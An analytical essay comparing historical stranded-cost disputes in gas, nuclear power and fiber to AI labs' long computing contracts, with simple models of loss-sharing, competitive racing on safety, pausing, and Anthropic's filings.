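Gas ran short in the 1970s, and pipelines that had to cut off customers faced lawsuits and angry politicians. After Congress began lifting price controls in 1978, pipelines bought as much gas as they could on long contracts. According to *Deregulatory Myopia* (Watkiss, 1988), they bought too much, and sellers used the shortage to demand high prices and high minimum purchases. Most contracts were take-or-pay, meaning the pipeline had to pay for the minimum even if it took less. *Gas Inventory Charges* (1990) puts the minimums at 70–95% of what the wells could deliver. A pipeline that paid for gas it didn't take could usually collect it later, typically within five years.

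FERC's *Pipeline Service Obligations and Revisions to Regulations Governing Self-Implementing Transportation* (1997) describes what followed. Everyone in the industry had expected demand and prices to keep rising. By 1983 gas demand was 17% lower than in 1979, because of a recession, warm winters and competition from other fuels, and nearly 20% of what the wells could deliver had no buyer. Pipelines' unpaid take-or-pay bills reached $5.15 billion at the end of 1983 and peaked at $10.7 billion in 1986. Between January 1983 and June 1987 pipelines ran up more than $24 billion of these obligations and paid $0.7 billion, or about 3%.

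Meanwhile, the pipelines' own customers had gained the right to leave. Local gas distributors used to owe pipelines a minimum bill, which covered part of the cost of gas they didn't buy. In 1984 FERC removed the cost of gas from those bills because these charges kept distributors from buying cheaper supplies elsewhere, and it later removed the remaining charges case by case. Like Anthropic, pipelines then had long commitments to suppliers but customers who could leave.

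Producers and pipelines eventually settled. According to the Department of Justice's *Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Petitioner v. Associated Gas Distributors, et al* (1989), a petition to the Supreme Court on FERC's behalf, the settlements relieved pipelines of $16 billion in existing liabilities and $28 billion in future ones. By the end of 1989, pipelines had paid about $8.6 billion for this relief, an average of 18.6 cents per dollar of liability.

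That average probably makes the settlements look cheaper than they were, since it counts future payments at face value. If the whole $8.6 billion had gone to clear the $16 billion already owed, the rate would have been 54 cents on the dollar. Settlements averaged 37 cents from April to September 1989 in a pipeline association's survey, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Settlements Reduce Take or Pay Exposure* (1990). *Resolving take-or-pay liabilities*, a discussion paper on the renegotiations, found considerable evidence that many disputes had ended in new terms or outright waivers, so some producers got nothing.

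### How regulators divided the settlement

FERC's Order No. 500, issued in 1987, split the $8.6 billion between pipelines and their customers. A pipeline that absorbed between 25% and 50% of its settlement costs could bill its customers directly for an equal share. It could then try to collect any remainder through a surcharge on all the gas it sold or carried.

| Settlement cost | Pipeline absorbs | Customers, direct bill | Customers, surcharge |
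|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million, pipeline absorbs 25% | $25 million | $25 million | $50 million |
| $100 million, pipeline absorbs 50% | $50 million | $50 million | 0 |
| Industry total by the end of 1989 | $3.4 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.8 billion |

Producers gave up 80% of their $44 billion in claims. Pipelines absorbed 39% of the remainder and passed the other 61% on to customers, so pipelines paid about 8% of the total claims and customers paid 12%. The producers' real loss was smaller than the claims they gave up, because they kept the gas and could sell it to someone else.

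FERC wanted to bill customers directly, based on how much each had cut its purchases since the early 1980s, so that those who had left for cheaper gas would pay more. A federal appeals court rejected this in December 1989. It reasoned that customers could no longer change what they had bought in 1983–86, and that for much of that time they had no warning that those purchases would affect a later bill. FERC responded with Order No. 528, which kept the pipelines' share of the costs and spread the rest more widely. Under the same reasoning, a utility that hasn't written an exit fee into a data center's tariff or contract may be unable to impose one after the customer has gone.

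Pipelines did much better the next time. In 1992 FERC's Order No. 636 made them separate the sale of gas from its transport, and almost all their remaining sales customers left at once. FERC let the pipelines recover 100% of the cost of the gas contracts they no longer needed as a result. In 1997 it reasoned that the market had mainly caused the earlier losses, while its own order had caused the new ones. By then, pipelines had filed to recover $1.7 billion under the new rule, compared with $10.4 billion under Orders 500 and 528.

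GAO (1993) reported that most of this money came from customers who needed guaranteed delivery, chiefly the local distributors that serve households. It also explained why state regulators might hesitate to charge industrial users more. A factory could switch fuels, connect directly to an interstate pipeline or move, and households would then have to cover its share of the fixed costs. A data center company choosing between states has the same advantage over residents, because it can build elsewhere.

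If a government stopped AI training by law, utilities could use FERC's reasoning to ask to recover all their costs. Their argument would be weaker than the pipelines' was, because the commission that sets electricity prices would not have ordered the halt. A fall in demand would instead be a reason to share the loss.

### The pipeline that went bankrupt

Columbia Gas Transmission, a major pipeline company in the eastern United States, was paying producers as much as $6.70 per thousand cubic feet of gas under old contracts, while the market price had fallen as low as about $1.30, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Columbia Gas Gets Court OK to Void Costly Contracts*. Columbia offered producers 60 cents on the dollar to end the contracts but failed to reach a settlement. Columbia and its parent filed for bankruptcy in July 1991, and the judge then let the pipeline reject the contracts, leaving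 producers to claim damages.

Producers waited more than four years for their money. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Columbia Gas Files Bankruptcy Plans* reported that the pipeline's plan distributed about $3.9 billion, of which producers got about $1.2 billion. The largest share, about $2.2 billion, went to the parent company, Columbia Gas System, which had lent heavily to the pipeline.

Other creditors had sued to challenge the parent's claims. To settle that case and keep the pipeline, the parent agreed to put in about $1 billion, roughly half of it by forgiving debt, according to the SEC's *Filings Under the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (1995). The parent's shareholders kept their stock, although the balance sheet in Columbia Gas System's *Form 8-K* (1995) shows the book value of their equity falling by $524 million, or about a third. Contract creditors can therefore take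 losses before shareholders have lost everything. An owner with money and a reason to keep the business can pay to settle with its creditors, and a cloud company with a large stake in a failing lab might want to do the same.

### Power plants: two sets of bonds, two outcomes

The Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of publicly owned utilities, started building five nuclear plants in the 1970s and finished one. It canceled Projects 4 and 5 in 1982 after years of cost overruns. The offering documents for the two projects' $2.25 billion of bonds had stated that 88 public utilities guaranteed the payments, according to Bernstein Litowitz Berger & Grossmann, a law firm that represented the bondholders.

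In June 1983 Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the guarantee was void because the state's public utilities had never had the legal authority to sign it. The court also found that the utilities had agreed to back bonds for plants they did not own, rather than to buy electricity, and had no duty to pay for a terminated project (Financial History, 2022). The utilities refused to pay, and the bonds defaulted. The SEC (1988) called the ruling the "precipitating factor in the default" when it closed its investigation.

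Some bonds that had cost $5,000 sold for as little as $700 soon afterward, according to Time's *Whoops! A $2 Billion Blunder*. Hagens Berman's *Washington Public Power Supply System Securities Litigation* says bondholders sued more than 200 defendants and won $700 million. That is 31 cents per dollar of bonds before legal fees. The Bond Buyer's *WPPSS* says they eventually got about 10 cents, perhaps because it counts years of unpaid interest. Either way, investors bore a loss that the contracts had assigned to electricity customers.

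Customers stood to pay a lot. *Washington Public Power Supply System Debacle*, a history by OPALCO, one of the 88 utilities, puts the utility's share at $45 million over 30 years. That would have raised its members' rates by 60%, and OPALCO filed for bankruptcy rather than pay.

Projects 1 and 3 never produced power either, but their bondholders got their money. The Bonneville Power Administration, the federal agency that sells the region's hydropower, had backed those bonds, and its contracts held up in court. Customers across the Northwest paid for both plants through their electricity rates. The same organization had abandoned similar reactors in the same decade, and the outcomes for bondholders differed because of whether the bonds' backer had the legal authority to promise payment and customers to collect it from. For a data center, the equivalent check is which company signed the power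 contract or guarantee, and whether anyone could later argue that it lacked the authority to sign.

### V.C. Summer

South Carolina's 2007 Base Load Review Act let a utility charge customers for the financing of a nuclear plant during construction, and for its prudent spending if it abandoned the project. South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) and the state-owned utility Santee Cooper later started building two reactors at the V.C. Summer site. They abandoned the reactors in July 2017, a few months after the builder, Westinghouse, went bankrupt. They had spent about $9 billion.

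SCE&G's customers had already paid about $2 billion by then, through nine rate increases. In December 2018 state regulators approved a plan for customers to pay about $2.3 billion more over 20 years, with lower monthly bills than at the peak. Toshiba had guaranteed the work of its subsidiary Westinghouse and paid the two utilities about $2.2 billion.

Shareholders also lost money, as shares in SCE&G's parent company, SCANA, fell by about 40% in the second half of 2017. Dominion Energy bought the company in early 2019. Santee Cooper had no shareholders, so its customers were left with roughly $4 billion of project debt, less whatever the utility could recover from Toshiba and in lawsuits.

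Advance approval protected the utility less than the law seemed to guarantee, because public anger forced lawmakers and regulators to revisit the terms. It still left customers paying more than $4 billion for reactors that never ran. The gas plants that Louisiana has approved for Meta's campus carry less of this risk because they are much easier to build and, once finished, can serve other customers.

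### Stranded costs when electricity markets opened

In the 1990s, several states decided to open their power markets to competition by letting customers choose their supplier. Utilities that had built expensive plants, many of them nuclear, could no longer expect to recover the cost. In 1995 the credit-rating agency Moody's estimated that utilities nationwide might be unable to recover about $135 billion.

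Customers paid most of what regulators approved. In Order No. 888 (1996), FERC let utilities seek to recover all their prudent costs when wholesale customers left, for the same reason it had given in the gas case. Most utilities had been recovering their costs until the rules changed. States did much the same for households. In 1998 Pennsylvania allowed PECO, the Philadelphia utility, to collect $5.26 billion through a charge on all customers' bills, even if they had switched to another supplier.

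The estimates proved wrong when power prices rose in the 2000s. PECO's reactors became very profitable for its parent, Exelon, while customers kept paying the charge until the end of 2010. A commission that fixes the loss on an unused plant at the bottom of a slump can make the same mistake unless it also gives customers a claim on later profits.

### Fiber: the investors lost

After Congress opened the US telephone market in 1996, companies raced to lay long-distance fiber because they expected internet traffic to keep multiplying. Carriers sold one another capacity and booked the proceeds as revenue, which made demand look stronger than it was. By 2001 they were using only a few percent of the fiber in the ground.

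These companies had no captive customers to charge. Global Crossing, which owned an international fiber network, went bankrupt in January 2002 owing about $12.4 billion. That August, two Asian investors agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company. WorldCom failed in July 2002 with $41 billion of debt, after an accounting fraud that hid the effect of falling prices. Its shareholders got nothing and its bondholders recovered about 36 cents on the dollar. In July 2002, Michael Powell, then chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, told the Senate that the industry had lost about $2 trillion of market value and 500,000 jobs.

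Phone bills didn't rise to pay for the empty cables. Later users gained because the new owners had bought the cables for so little that they could sell capacity cheaply, and internet companies built their services on it. Wang and Chen draw a similar lesson from the dot-com boom of the same years, noting that the internet became central to the economy although many listed internet companies had been greatly overvalued.

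### What the cases change in the worked example

| Case | Who was supposed to bear the loss | Who bore it |
|---|---|---|
| Gas contracts | Pipelines | Producers gave up 80% of the claims; customers paid 12%, pipelines 8% |
| Washington Projects 4 and 5 | Customers of 88 utilities | Bondholders, who recovered 31 cents on the dollar or less |
| V.C. Summer (SCE&G's share) | Customers, for prudent spending | Customers (over $4 billion), Toshiba and SCANA's shareholders |
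| Power plants in the 1990s | Customers, until the rules changed | Mostly customers |
| Fiber | Shareholders, then lenders | Shareholders, then lenders |

The result for Case A, the plateau, changes most. In the example, the lab pays $9.6 billion for capacity it doesn't use, which is 100% of the loss. If it settled for 18.6 to 54 cents on the dollar, as pipelines did, it would pay $1.8–5.2 billion, and the site's owners would lose the other $4.4–7.8 billion. The lenders would still get all their money back. A take-or-pay contract gives a supplier a strong claim, but how much the supplier collects depends on what each side could do without the other.

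Case B fits past losses better. Its lenders lose 44% of what they are owed if new tenants pay half the old price, and about 74% if new tenants pay a quarter. WorldCom's bondholders lost about 64%, though they had no chips to seize and the company's fraud increased their losses.

The cases support the example's assumption that customers could have to pay the power plant's unpaid balance, which is $1.8 billion after year 14. Customers have avoided such costs mainly when a court voided the contract or a regulator made the company share them.

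### Where AI differs

Chips lose value much faster than gas or fiber. Gas that a pipeline company refused stayed in the ground, and fiber laid in 2000 was still useful 20 years later. Unused chip time can't be sold later, and the chip itself may be obsolete in five years. The gas disputes took most of a decade, longer than the chips would last, so AI suppliers have a strong reason to settle quickly, even at a discount. Whoever ends up with the chips is also less likely to see a recovery like Exelon's.

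Many buyers of AI infrastructure are richer than the gas pipelines were. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta could pay for years of unused capacity, so a guarantee from one of them is worth far more than one from a pipeline in 1985. But wealth alone doesn't ensure payment, since most of the pipelines that refused to pay were solvent. Suppliers have more leverage over a lab than gas producers had over pipelines. A pipeline with too much gas could risk offending a producer, but if scaling stalled, a lab would still need 60% of the site to serve its users, and a cloud company could threaten to cut it off. Labs would therefore probably pay more to settle than the pipelines did.

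Electricity customers now have protections that gas customers lacked, because large-load tariffs spell out minimum charges, exit fees and collateral in advance. That answers the court's objection to billing customers for past decisions. However, FERC abolished similar minimum payments for gas during a glut because they kept customers from buying cheaper supplies. If power prices fell sharply in a stall, data center companies could make the same argument. Regulators have a better reason to keep minimum demand charges, which mostly cover the fixed cost of plants and lines, but FERC eventually removed fixed costs from the gas minimums too.

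Pipelines had thousands of contracts with many producers, so no single settlement decided the outcome. Two labs account for most of the large AI computing contracts, and several of their suppliers are also their shareholders. A supplier that owns shares in a lab may prefer to take more shares instead of cash, which would keep the lab in business and shift the loss to its other investors.

A supplier's close ties to a customer can also hurt the supplier if the customer goes bankrupt. Lucent, a telecom equipment maker, lent its customer Winstar the money to buy Lucent's equipment. Winstar repaid $188 million in December 2000 and went bankrupt four months later. The courts decided that Lucent had enough influence over Winstar to count as an insider. That allowed them to recover payments made up to a year before the bankruptcy, instead of the usual 90 days, and they ordered Lucent to return the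 money. A chip maker or cloud company that finances an AI lab and then presses it for early repayment could face the same claim.

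## Work out how the split of losses changes what a lab gains by continuing

Gas pipeline companies signed contracts for more gas than they could sell, and later refused to pay for it. An AI lab also makes two decisions, first how much computing to sign for and then, once it owes the money, whether to keep training larger models. The share of any loss that the lab would bear affects how much risk it accepts when it signs. After that, the share matters mainly if the lab might be unable to pay.

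### The threshold for signing

Suppose a computing contract will bring a lab a gain G if scaling pays off and cause a loss L if it stalls. Let p be the chance that scaling pays off, and s the lab's loss share, the fraction of L that the lab itself would bear. The lab expects to come out ahead if:

pG > (1 − p)sL

Solving for p gives the lowest chance of success at which the lab should sign:

p = sL / (G + sL)

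With G = 100 and L = 50, a lab that bears the whole loss needs a 50/150, or 33%, chance of success to break even. If suppliers, lenders and others would bear 60% of the loss, the lab's share, s, is 0.4 and it needs only a 20/120, or 17%, chance.

If the chance of success is 25%, the lab with the smaller share of the losses signs the contract, because it expects to gain 0.25 × 100 − 0.75 × 20 = 10. The other parties expect to lose 22.5, so the expected loss for all parties combined is 12.5.

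Those other parties may charge for the risk. To break even, they would need to receive 90 if the contract succeeds, since 0.25 × 90 = 0.75 × 30. The lab would then keep only 10 of its 100 gain and expect to lose 12.5, so it would not sign. Bearing a smaller share of the losses therefore lowers a lab's threshold only to the extent that the other parties have not charged for the risk. A lender charges for it by raising the interest rate for a risky borrower. Households that end up paying for an unneeded gas plant have not charged for it, and a lender that expects a government rescue charges too little.

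The share of losses a lab bears also depends on the size of its bet, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. A lab worth 100 that risks 50 bears the whole loss. If it risks 500, it bears a fifth. If the gain from success is twice the total loss in both cases, the chance of success the lab needs for continuing to be worthwhile falls from 33% to 9%, unless its suppliers charge more or refuse the deal.

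Labs don't keep all the gains either. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that a planner who counted everyone's benefits would value a small improvement in capability 17% more than its developer does. If the gain to everyone were 117 instead of 100, the contract would be worth signing at a 30% chance, still far above the 17% chance at which the lab would sign. The estimate also assumes rivals' strategies stay fixed, although much AI spending is a response to rivals.

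### Two labs deciding at once

Suppose two established labs are each considering this contract. If only one signs and scaling pays off, it gains 100, half of it by taking customers from the other lab, which loses 50. If both sign, each gains 50. At a 25% chance of success, one lab can expect these results:

| Expected result for one lab | It bears the whole loss | It bears 40% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
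| Both labs sign | −25 | −2.5 |
| Only its rival signs | −12.5 | −12.5 |
| Only this lab signs | −12.5 | +10 |
| Neither signs | 0 | 0 |

Whatever its rival does, a lab does better by staying out if it bears the whole loss, and by signing if it bears 40%. When each lab bears 40%, both therefore sign, and each expects to lose 2.5. The labs, their lenders and their suppliers would all be better off if neither lab had signed.

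### Signing early to keep a rival out

A lab that signs first may change its rival's decision. Dixit (1979) argued that an established firm's decisions before a competitor arrives can change what the competitor expects to happen if it enters, and he developed the argument in an influential 1980 article. Michael Spence had argued in 1977 that firms hold idle capacity to keep others out. According to the lecture notes *Entry Deterrence and Predation*, Dixit showed that Spence's result relied on a threat the firm would not carry out once the competitor had entered, so the equilibrium was not subgame-perfect.

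A take-or-pay contract makes a lab's threat to cut prices more believable. The lab has to pay for the chips whether or not it uses them, so serving one more customer costs it almost nothing, and it would rather cut prices than leave the chips idle. A contract that the lab can end on 90 days' notice is a weaker deterrent.

One lab's contract for capacity can deter a newcomer but prompt an established rival to sign its own. Suppose the first lab's capacity would cut a second lab's gain from 100 to 40, and the second lab's 40% share of the loss would be 20. A newcomer would need a 20/(40 + 20), or 33%, chance of success to sign, so it would stay out if the chance were 25%. An established rival that would lose 50 in customers by staying out would need only 20/(40 + 50 + 20), or 18%, so it would sign at the same 25% chance.

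In Ramey's *Capacity, Entry, and Forward Induction*, a newcomer can also drive out an established firm by committing to enough capacity. This is possible when the established firm has fixed costs that it can avoid by leaving the market. To prevent it, the established firm typically has to build less at the start. A lab with long take-or-pay contracts can't avoid its fixed costs by leaving, short of bankruptcy, so it is harder to drive out than a lab with short contracts.

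### Racing on safety

Labs can also compete by taking less care. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI then succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds a rival's success, from 0 if it doesn't care to 1 if that would be as bad as a disaster. With n teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses:

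safety = µ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With µ = 1 and full enmity, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is 0.5, both choose full safety.

The model doesn't include debt, but debt would plausibly raise enmity. A lab with large fixed payments might go bankrupt if a rival took its customers, while one with few obligations can survive coming second. If debt raised enmity from 0.6 to 0.9 in the two-team case, safety would fall from 0.83 to 0.56.

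The model also suggests why matching a rival's capacity could be dangerous. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.6 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.6. If its rival contracts for enough computing to cut the lead to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.1.

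Each team in this model chooses once and can't react to the others. Results from newer models that allow for timing differ on whether danger restrains a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players fear coming second so much that they race however large the shared catastrophe would be. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance toward a safety threshold and find that low risk sustains perpetual racing but high risk rules it out.

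The disagreement probably depends on how well a firm can see and respond to what its rival does. Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams know either their own capabilities or everyone's. Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden capabilities make it harder to sustain a slower pace. Both results are plausible. A team that moves only once cuts corners when it learns that a rival is close, but firms that compete repeatedly can reward restraint only if they can see it. In practice they see it late, because labs use new models internally before releasing them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this delay.

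### What a pause costs after signing

Once a lab has signed a take-or-pay contract, it owes the payments whether or not it trains, so they don't affect the choice between continuing and pausing. If it pauses, it loses the value of the idle capacity, as well as customers, staff and its technical lead to rivals that keep training.

The contract still changes the decision, because it removes the saving from pausing. Suppose a lab pays $12 billion a year for training capacity and concludes that the training is now worth only $5 billion. If it could cancel, it would stop and be $7 billion better off. Under a take-or-pay contract with resale at 30% of the price, stopping recovers only $3.6 billion, which is less than the training is worth, so the lab keeps training. In a shortage, the lab could resell the capacity for close to the full price and would have good reason to stop.

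It could also use the chips to serve customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes that the value of customers' computing rises with the square root of the amount. If a lab splits its chips evenly between training and customers, moving all of them to customers doubles the customers' capacity but raises its value by only 41%. A lab that earns $10 billion a year from customers would therefore earn another $4.1 billion. If the training was worth $5 billion a year, the pause would cost the lab $0.9 billion a year plus the lost ground. The model also limits how much computing customers can use. If the lab had already reached that limit and couldn't resell the extra computing, the pause would cost the full $5 billion.

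The market share a lab would lose to rivals by stopping is harder to measure. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* presents a model in which an AI system whose rivals keep up with the frontier loses market share at a rate of 2.78 a year in natural logs, so its share halves about every three months. At that rate, a lab that released nothing new for six months would keep about a quarter of its share. If every lab stopped at once, this loss would largely disappear.

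How much of its technical lead a lab could recover after a pause is disputed. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* compares two cases. In one, a lab resumes training and quickly catches up to where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at its old pace and stays behind by the length of the pause. The post argues that the truth lies between these cases and that a lab probably would not catch up fully, because revenue, experienced staff and AI research tools all build on earlier progress.

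A paused lab would still benefit from its computing contracts. Its suppliers would keep delivering chips, so it would reach each later level of capability with more computing than if it hadn't paused, as *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) points out. If a lab's computing tripled every year, which is Amodei's rough figure for how fast the industry is building, it would have 1.7 times as much after six months. Rivals that hadn't paused would also have more chips, plus six months of extra progress.

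Staff may leave during a pause. The forum post *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that top researchers would move to labs that were still training, though its author admits to knowing little about how labs are run. It recommends that labs warn staff early, plan other work for them and offer paid time off. A commenter added that a pause would reduce the value of pay given in company shares, and suggested paying staff mostly in money.

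A lab weighs these costs against the danger that a pause avoids, and it may count only its own share of that danger too. Suppose training carries a 1% monthly risk of a catastrophe that would destroy a lab worth 100 and cost everyone else 1,000. Pausing for six months avoids a risk of about 6%, which is worth 6 to the lab and 64 to everyone, including the lab. *Agreements Have a Clock* separates the danger of training a stronger model from the danger of having the current one in use. A pause stops only the danger from training, and a lab that uses its training chips to serve customers instead may increase the danger from use.

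### The gamble of a lab that can't cover its debts

So far the lab has been able to pay what it owes. Suppose instead that it owes 50 and would be worth 40 if it cut back. If it continues with a larger model, it has a 20% chance of being worth 150 and an 80% chance of being worth nothing.

| | Cuts back | Presses on and succeeds | Presses on and fails | Presses on, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
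| Worth of the lab | 40 | 150 | 0 | 30 |
| Creditors, owed 50 | 40 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Shareholders | 0 | 100 | 0 | 20 |

Continuing is worth less in total than stopping, 30 against 40, but more to shareholders, 20 against 0. Because shareholders get nothing if the lab stops, any chance of success makes continuing worthwhile for them. Economists call this kind of risk-taking gambling for resurrection.

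If the lab also had 100 in cash, its shareholders would prefer to cut back. Cutting back would give them 40 + 100 − 50 = 90, while pressing on would give them 200 if it succeeded and 50 if it failed, or 80 on average. In this example, shareholders prefer the choice that is better overall only if the lab has more than 37.5 in cash, which is three-quarters of its debt. If the lab has already spent its cash on an earlier bet, its shareholders again gain more by pressing on, as in the table.

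Anthropic has little reason to gamble now. In October it still had nearly all of the $141 billion it had raised, according to Mowshowitz. It would have more reason to gamble if sales stopped growing before the much larger payments due from 2028 to 2030.

Creditors can prevent the gamble by reducing the debt from 50 to just under 12.5, so that shareholders get slightly more by cutting back than by pressing on. The creditors then collect about 12 for certain instead of 10 on average. This recovery of roughly 25 cents on the dollar is within the range of the gas settlements. Such a deal is easier to reach with a few large suppliers than with hundreds of bondholders, because each creditor would prefer that the others take the loss.

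The example also assumes that shareholders decide, but they don't fully control Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that gives a company owned by the co-founders 50.1% of the vote on most matters but no claim on profits. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the board. Directors must also weigh the public benefit against shareholders' returns. These rules let Anthropic turn down a gamble that would favor its shareholders but don't require it to. The co-founders also gain from a higher share price through any ordinary shares they own.

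### Commitments as a reason to race

One argument that fixed commitments force labs to race is that their customers can leave. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," Anthropic says in its prospectus, in a passage about its computing commitments quoted by Kahn. The company also expects its growth rate to decline over time. If customers move to whichever lab has the best model, each lab needs a better one every few months to earn the revenue that its contracts assume. Training that model takes more computing, which requires more commitments. Amodei has admitted that Anthropic struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*. In an idealised experiment, falling behind in an AI race led to unsafe development (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised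 AI Race Experiment*, 2026), and a lab with heavy fixed payments has more to fear from falling behind.

But a solvent lab owes the same amount whether or not it trains a new model. The debt makes revenue more urgent, though a lab can also raise revenue by selling its existing models better. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, doubts that racing to build the biggest models is the best sales pitch. Labs can also accept the disadvantages of slowing down. Lotz (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive disclosed a training delay in November.

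The commitments therefore raise the cost of slowing down alone much more than the cost of slowing down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work without losing commercial advantage. Coordination may preserve labs' positions relative to each other, but if slower progress also meant that customers' spending grew more slowly, every lab would still owe its scheduled payments, and the most indebted would have the strongest reason to break the agreement.

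### Commitments as a reason for caution

Amodei argued the opposite in his interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks that even if AI improves as fast as he expects, the revenue could take one to five years to follow, and a lab that had ordered too much computing would go bankrupt in the meantime. He therefore buys enough to support hundreds of billions of dollars of revenue, not trillions, and accepts that Anthropic may not be able to meet all the demand. He accused some unnamed rivals of "YOLOing", or spending without working out the risks (also reported in Fortune, 2026).

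The threshold formula supports him if bankruptcy would destroy a valuable business. Suppose a lab would bear only 20 of a contract's loss, but would also lose a business worth 80 if it failed. It is risking 100 to gain 100, so it needs a 50% chance of success. If it bore the whole loss on the contract and survived, it would need only a 33% chance.

Patel replied that extra computing is worth more when a competitor is buying it too. Amodei conceded that there would be some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. Rivals who think as he does will hold back, but a single lab willing to risk bankruptcy can still put pressure on them. An industry-wide stall would also weaken the case for caution, because the business a lab is trying to protect would be worth less. Fear of bankruptcy leads a lab to order less computing, but once it has signed the contracts, the same fear gives it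 a reason to keep revenue growing.

### Losses that fall on other people

In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic's IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) argues that workers, small investors and retirees will be left with the losses when Anthropic's bills come due. He points to circular deals between AI companies and to 2026 results that had not been formally audited. If investors can't see the risk, they can't demand compensation for it, and a lab can sign contracts it would refuse if it were risking only its own money.

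Governments could have a similar effect. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that a government can't credibly promise not to rescue an industry that is critical to the economy. The help might come as cheap loans or contracts instead of a bailout. The paper is about catastrophes caused by AI, which would be more likely than a slump in demand to force an emergency response. It also accepts that a disaster might lead to a regulatory backlash instead of a rescue.

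The reply depends on who bears the loss. In the example of a demand shortfall, the utility and its customers bore only 1.4% of it. If a lab avoided that share of its losses, its threshold for continuing would fall from 33.3% to 33.0%. That may still be unfair to households, but it would hardly affect how fast labs build. Owners and lenders bore nearly all the rest, and they can charge for the risk. The strength of Scherer's argument therefore depends on whether they have charged too little. If they have, the effect could be large, since the 17% threshold assumes that others bear 60% of the loss without charging for it.

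A share sale also moves some of the risk to new investors, which makes expansion cheaper. But it gives the lab cash, which makes a desperate gamble less likely.

### Spare capacity and rivalry

The split may also hardly matter, if a lab that stops training can use its chips to serve customers and a lab that keeps training does so because of its rivals. Amodei told Patel that how a lab divides its computing between research and customers depends on demand, with research getting less when demand is higher than expected. Carpinelli and colleagues found in January 2026 that data centers were heavily used and could pay for themselves quickly at current prices, which suggests that customers would use the spare chips.

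Anthropic's stated position also puts rivalry first. Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as ruling out slowing down alone, except for admitting outside evaluators. He also reads it as warning that the business will lose to rivals unless AI does more of the work of improving AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. None of these reasons depends on who would pay for an idle data center.

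The argument about spare capacity is strongest when computing is scarce. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* notes that proposals to move large amounts of computing to customers assume customers can use it. They might not be able to in a stall, and Carpinelli and colleagues also warn that future demand is uncertain.

A lab that expects falling behind a rival to be ruinous will sign the contract whatever its share of the losses. In the two-lab example at a 25% chance of success, suppose the other lab has already signed. A lab that bears 40% of the loss will also sign if staying out would cost it more than 10 when scaling succeeds. A lab that bears the whole loss will sign only if staying out would cost it more than 100, which is twice what it could lose on the contract. The split therefore changes the decision only when staying out would cost between 10 and 100.

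## Check the incentives against what labs have done

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed some of their training and also signed or enlarged many of their biggest computing contracts. Their decisions are a rough test of whether fixed payments push labs to race, make them careful, lead them to gamble with other people's money, or matter less than competition between labs.

### Anthropic's slower quarter

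In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that it must expand revenue rapidly, which gives some support to the idea that commitments force a lab to race. What happened when its growth slowed is better evidence, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and 47% in the third. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that price cuts and discounts had reduced revenue by about $600 million, roughly a tenth of the increase Anthropic would otherwise have had. Mowshowitz thinks the practical quality of the company's models also suffered for a while. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive.

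If he is right, a lab has to keep releasing better models to earn the revenue its contracts assume. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old. Anthropic could keep some of that revenue if it stopped releasing models, since customers often switch to a new version simply because it is there.

Anthropic's revenue still rose by $5.4 billion in its weaker quarter. In a market growing this fast, a lab that falls behind for a few months may keep growing, but more slowly. Anthropic also had nearly twice the cash it needed for the next year's payments, so it could afford a slow quarter.

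### How much computing a halt would idle

The cost of stopping training depends on how a lab splits its computing between research and customers. Press accounts disagree about Anthropic's split in the first half of 2026. Kahn reported $9.7 billion in computing and infrastructure costs for research alone. That can't be right, because Anthropic's total compute and infrastructure expense for the period was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The $9.7 billion is probably the whole research and development budget, including salaries.

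Kahn's figure for serving customers, $2.4 billion, does fit the total:

$2.4 billion / $8.945 billion = 27%

The other 73%, or $6.5 billion, went mostly to research. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) similarly puts the share spent on serving customers at less than a third. Both figures are estimates, because the cost of serving customers may include things other than computing, and some of the remainder may serve free users.

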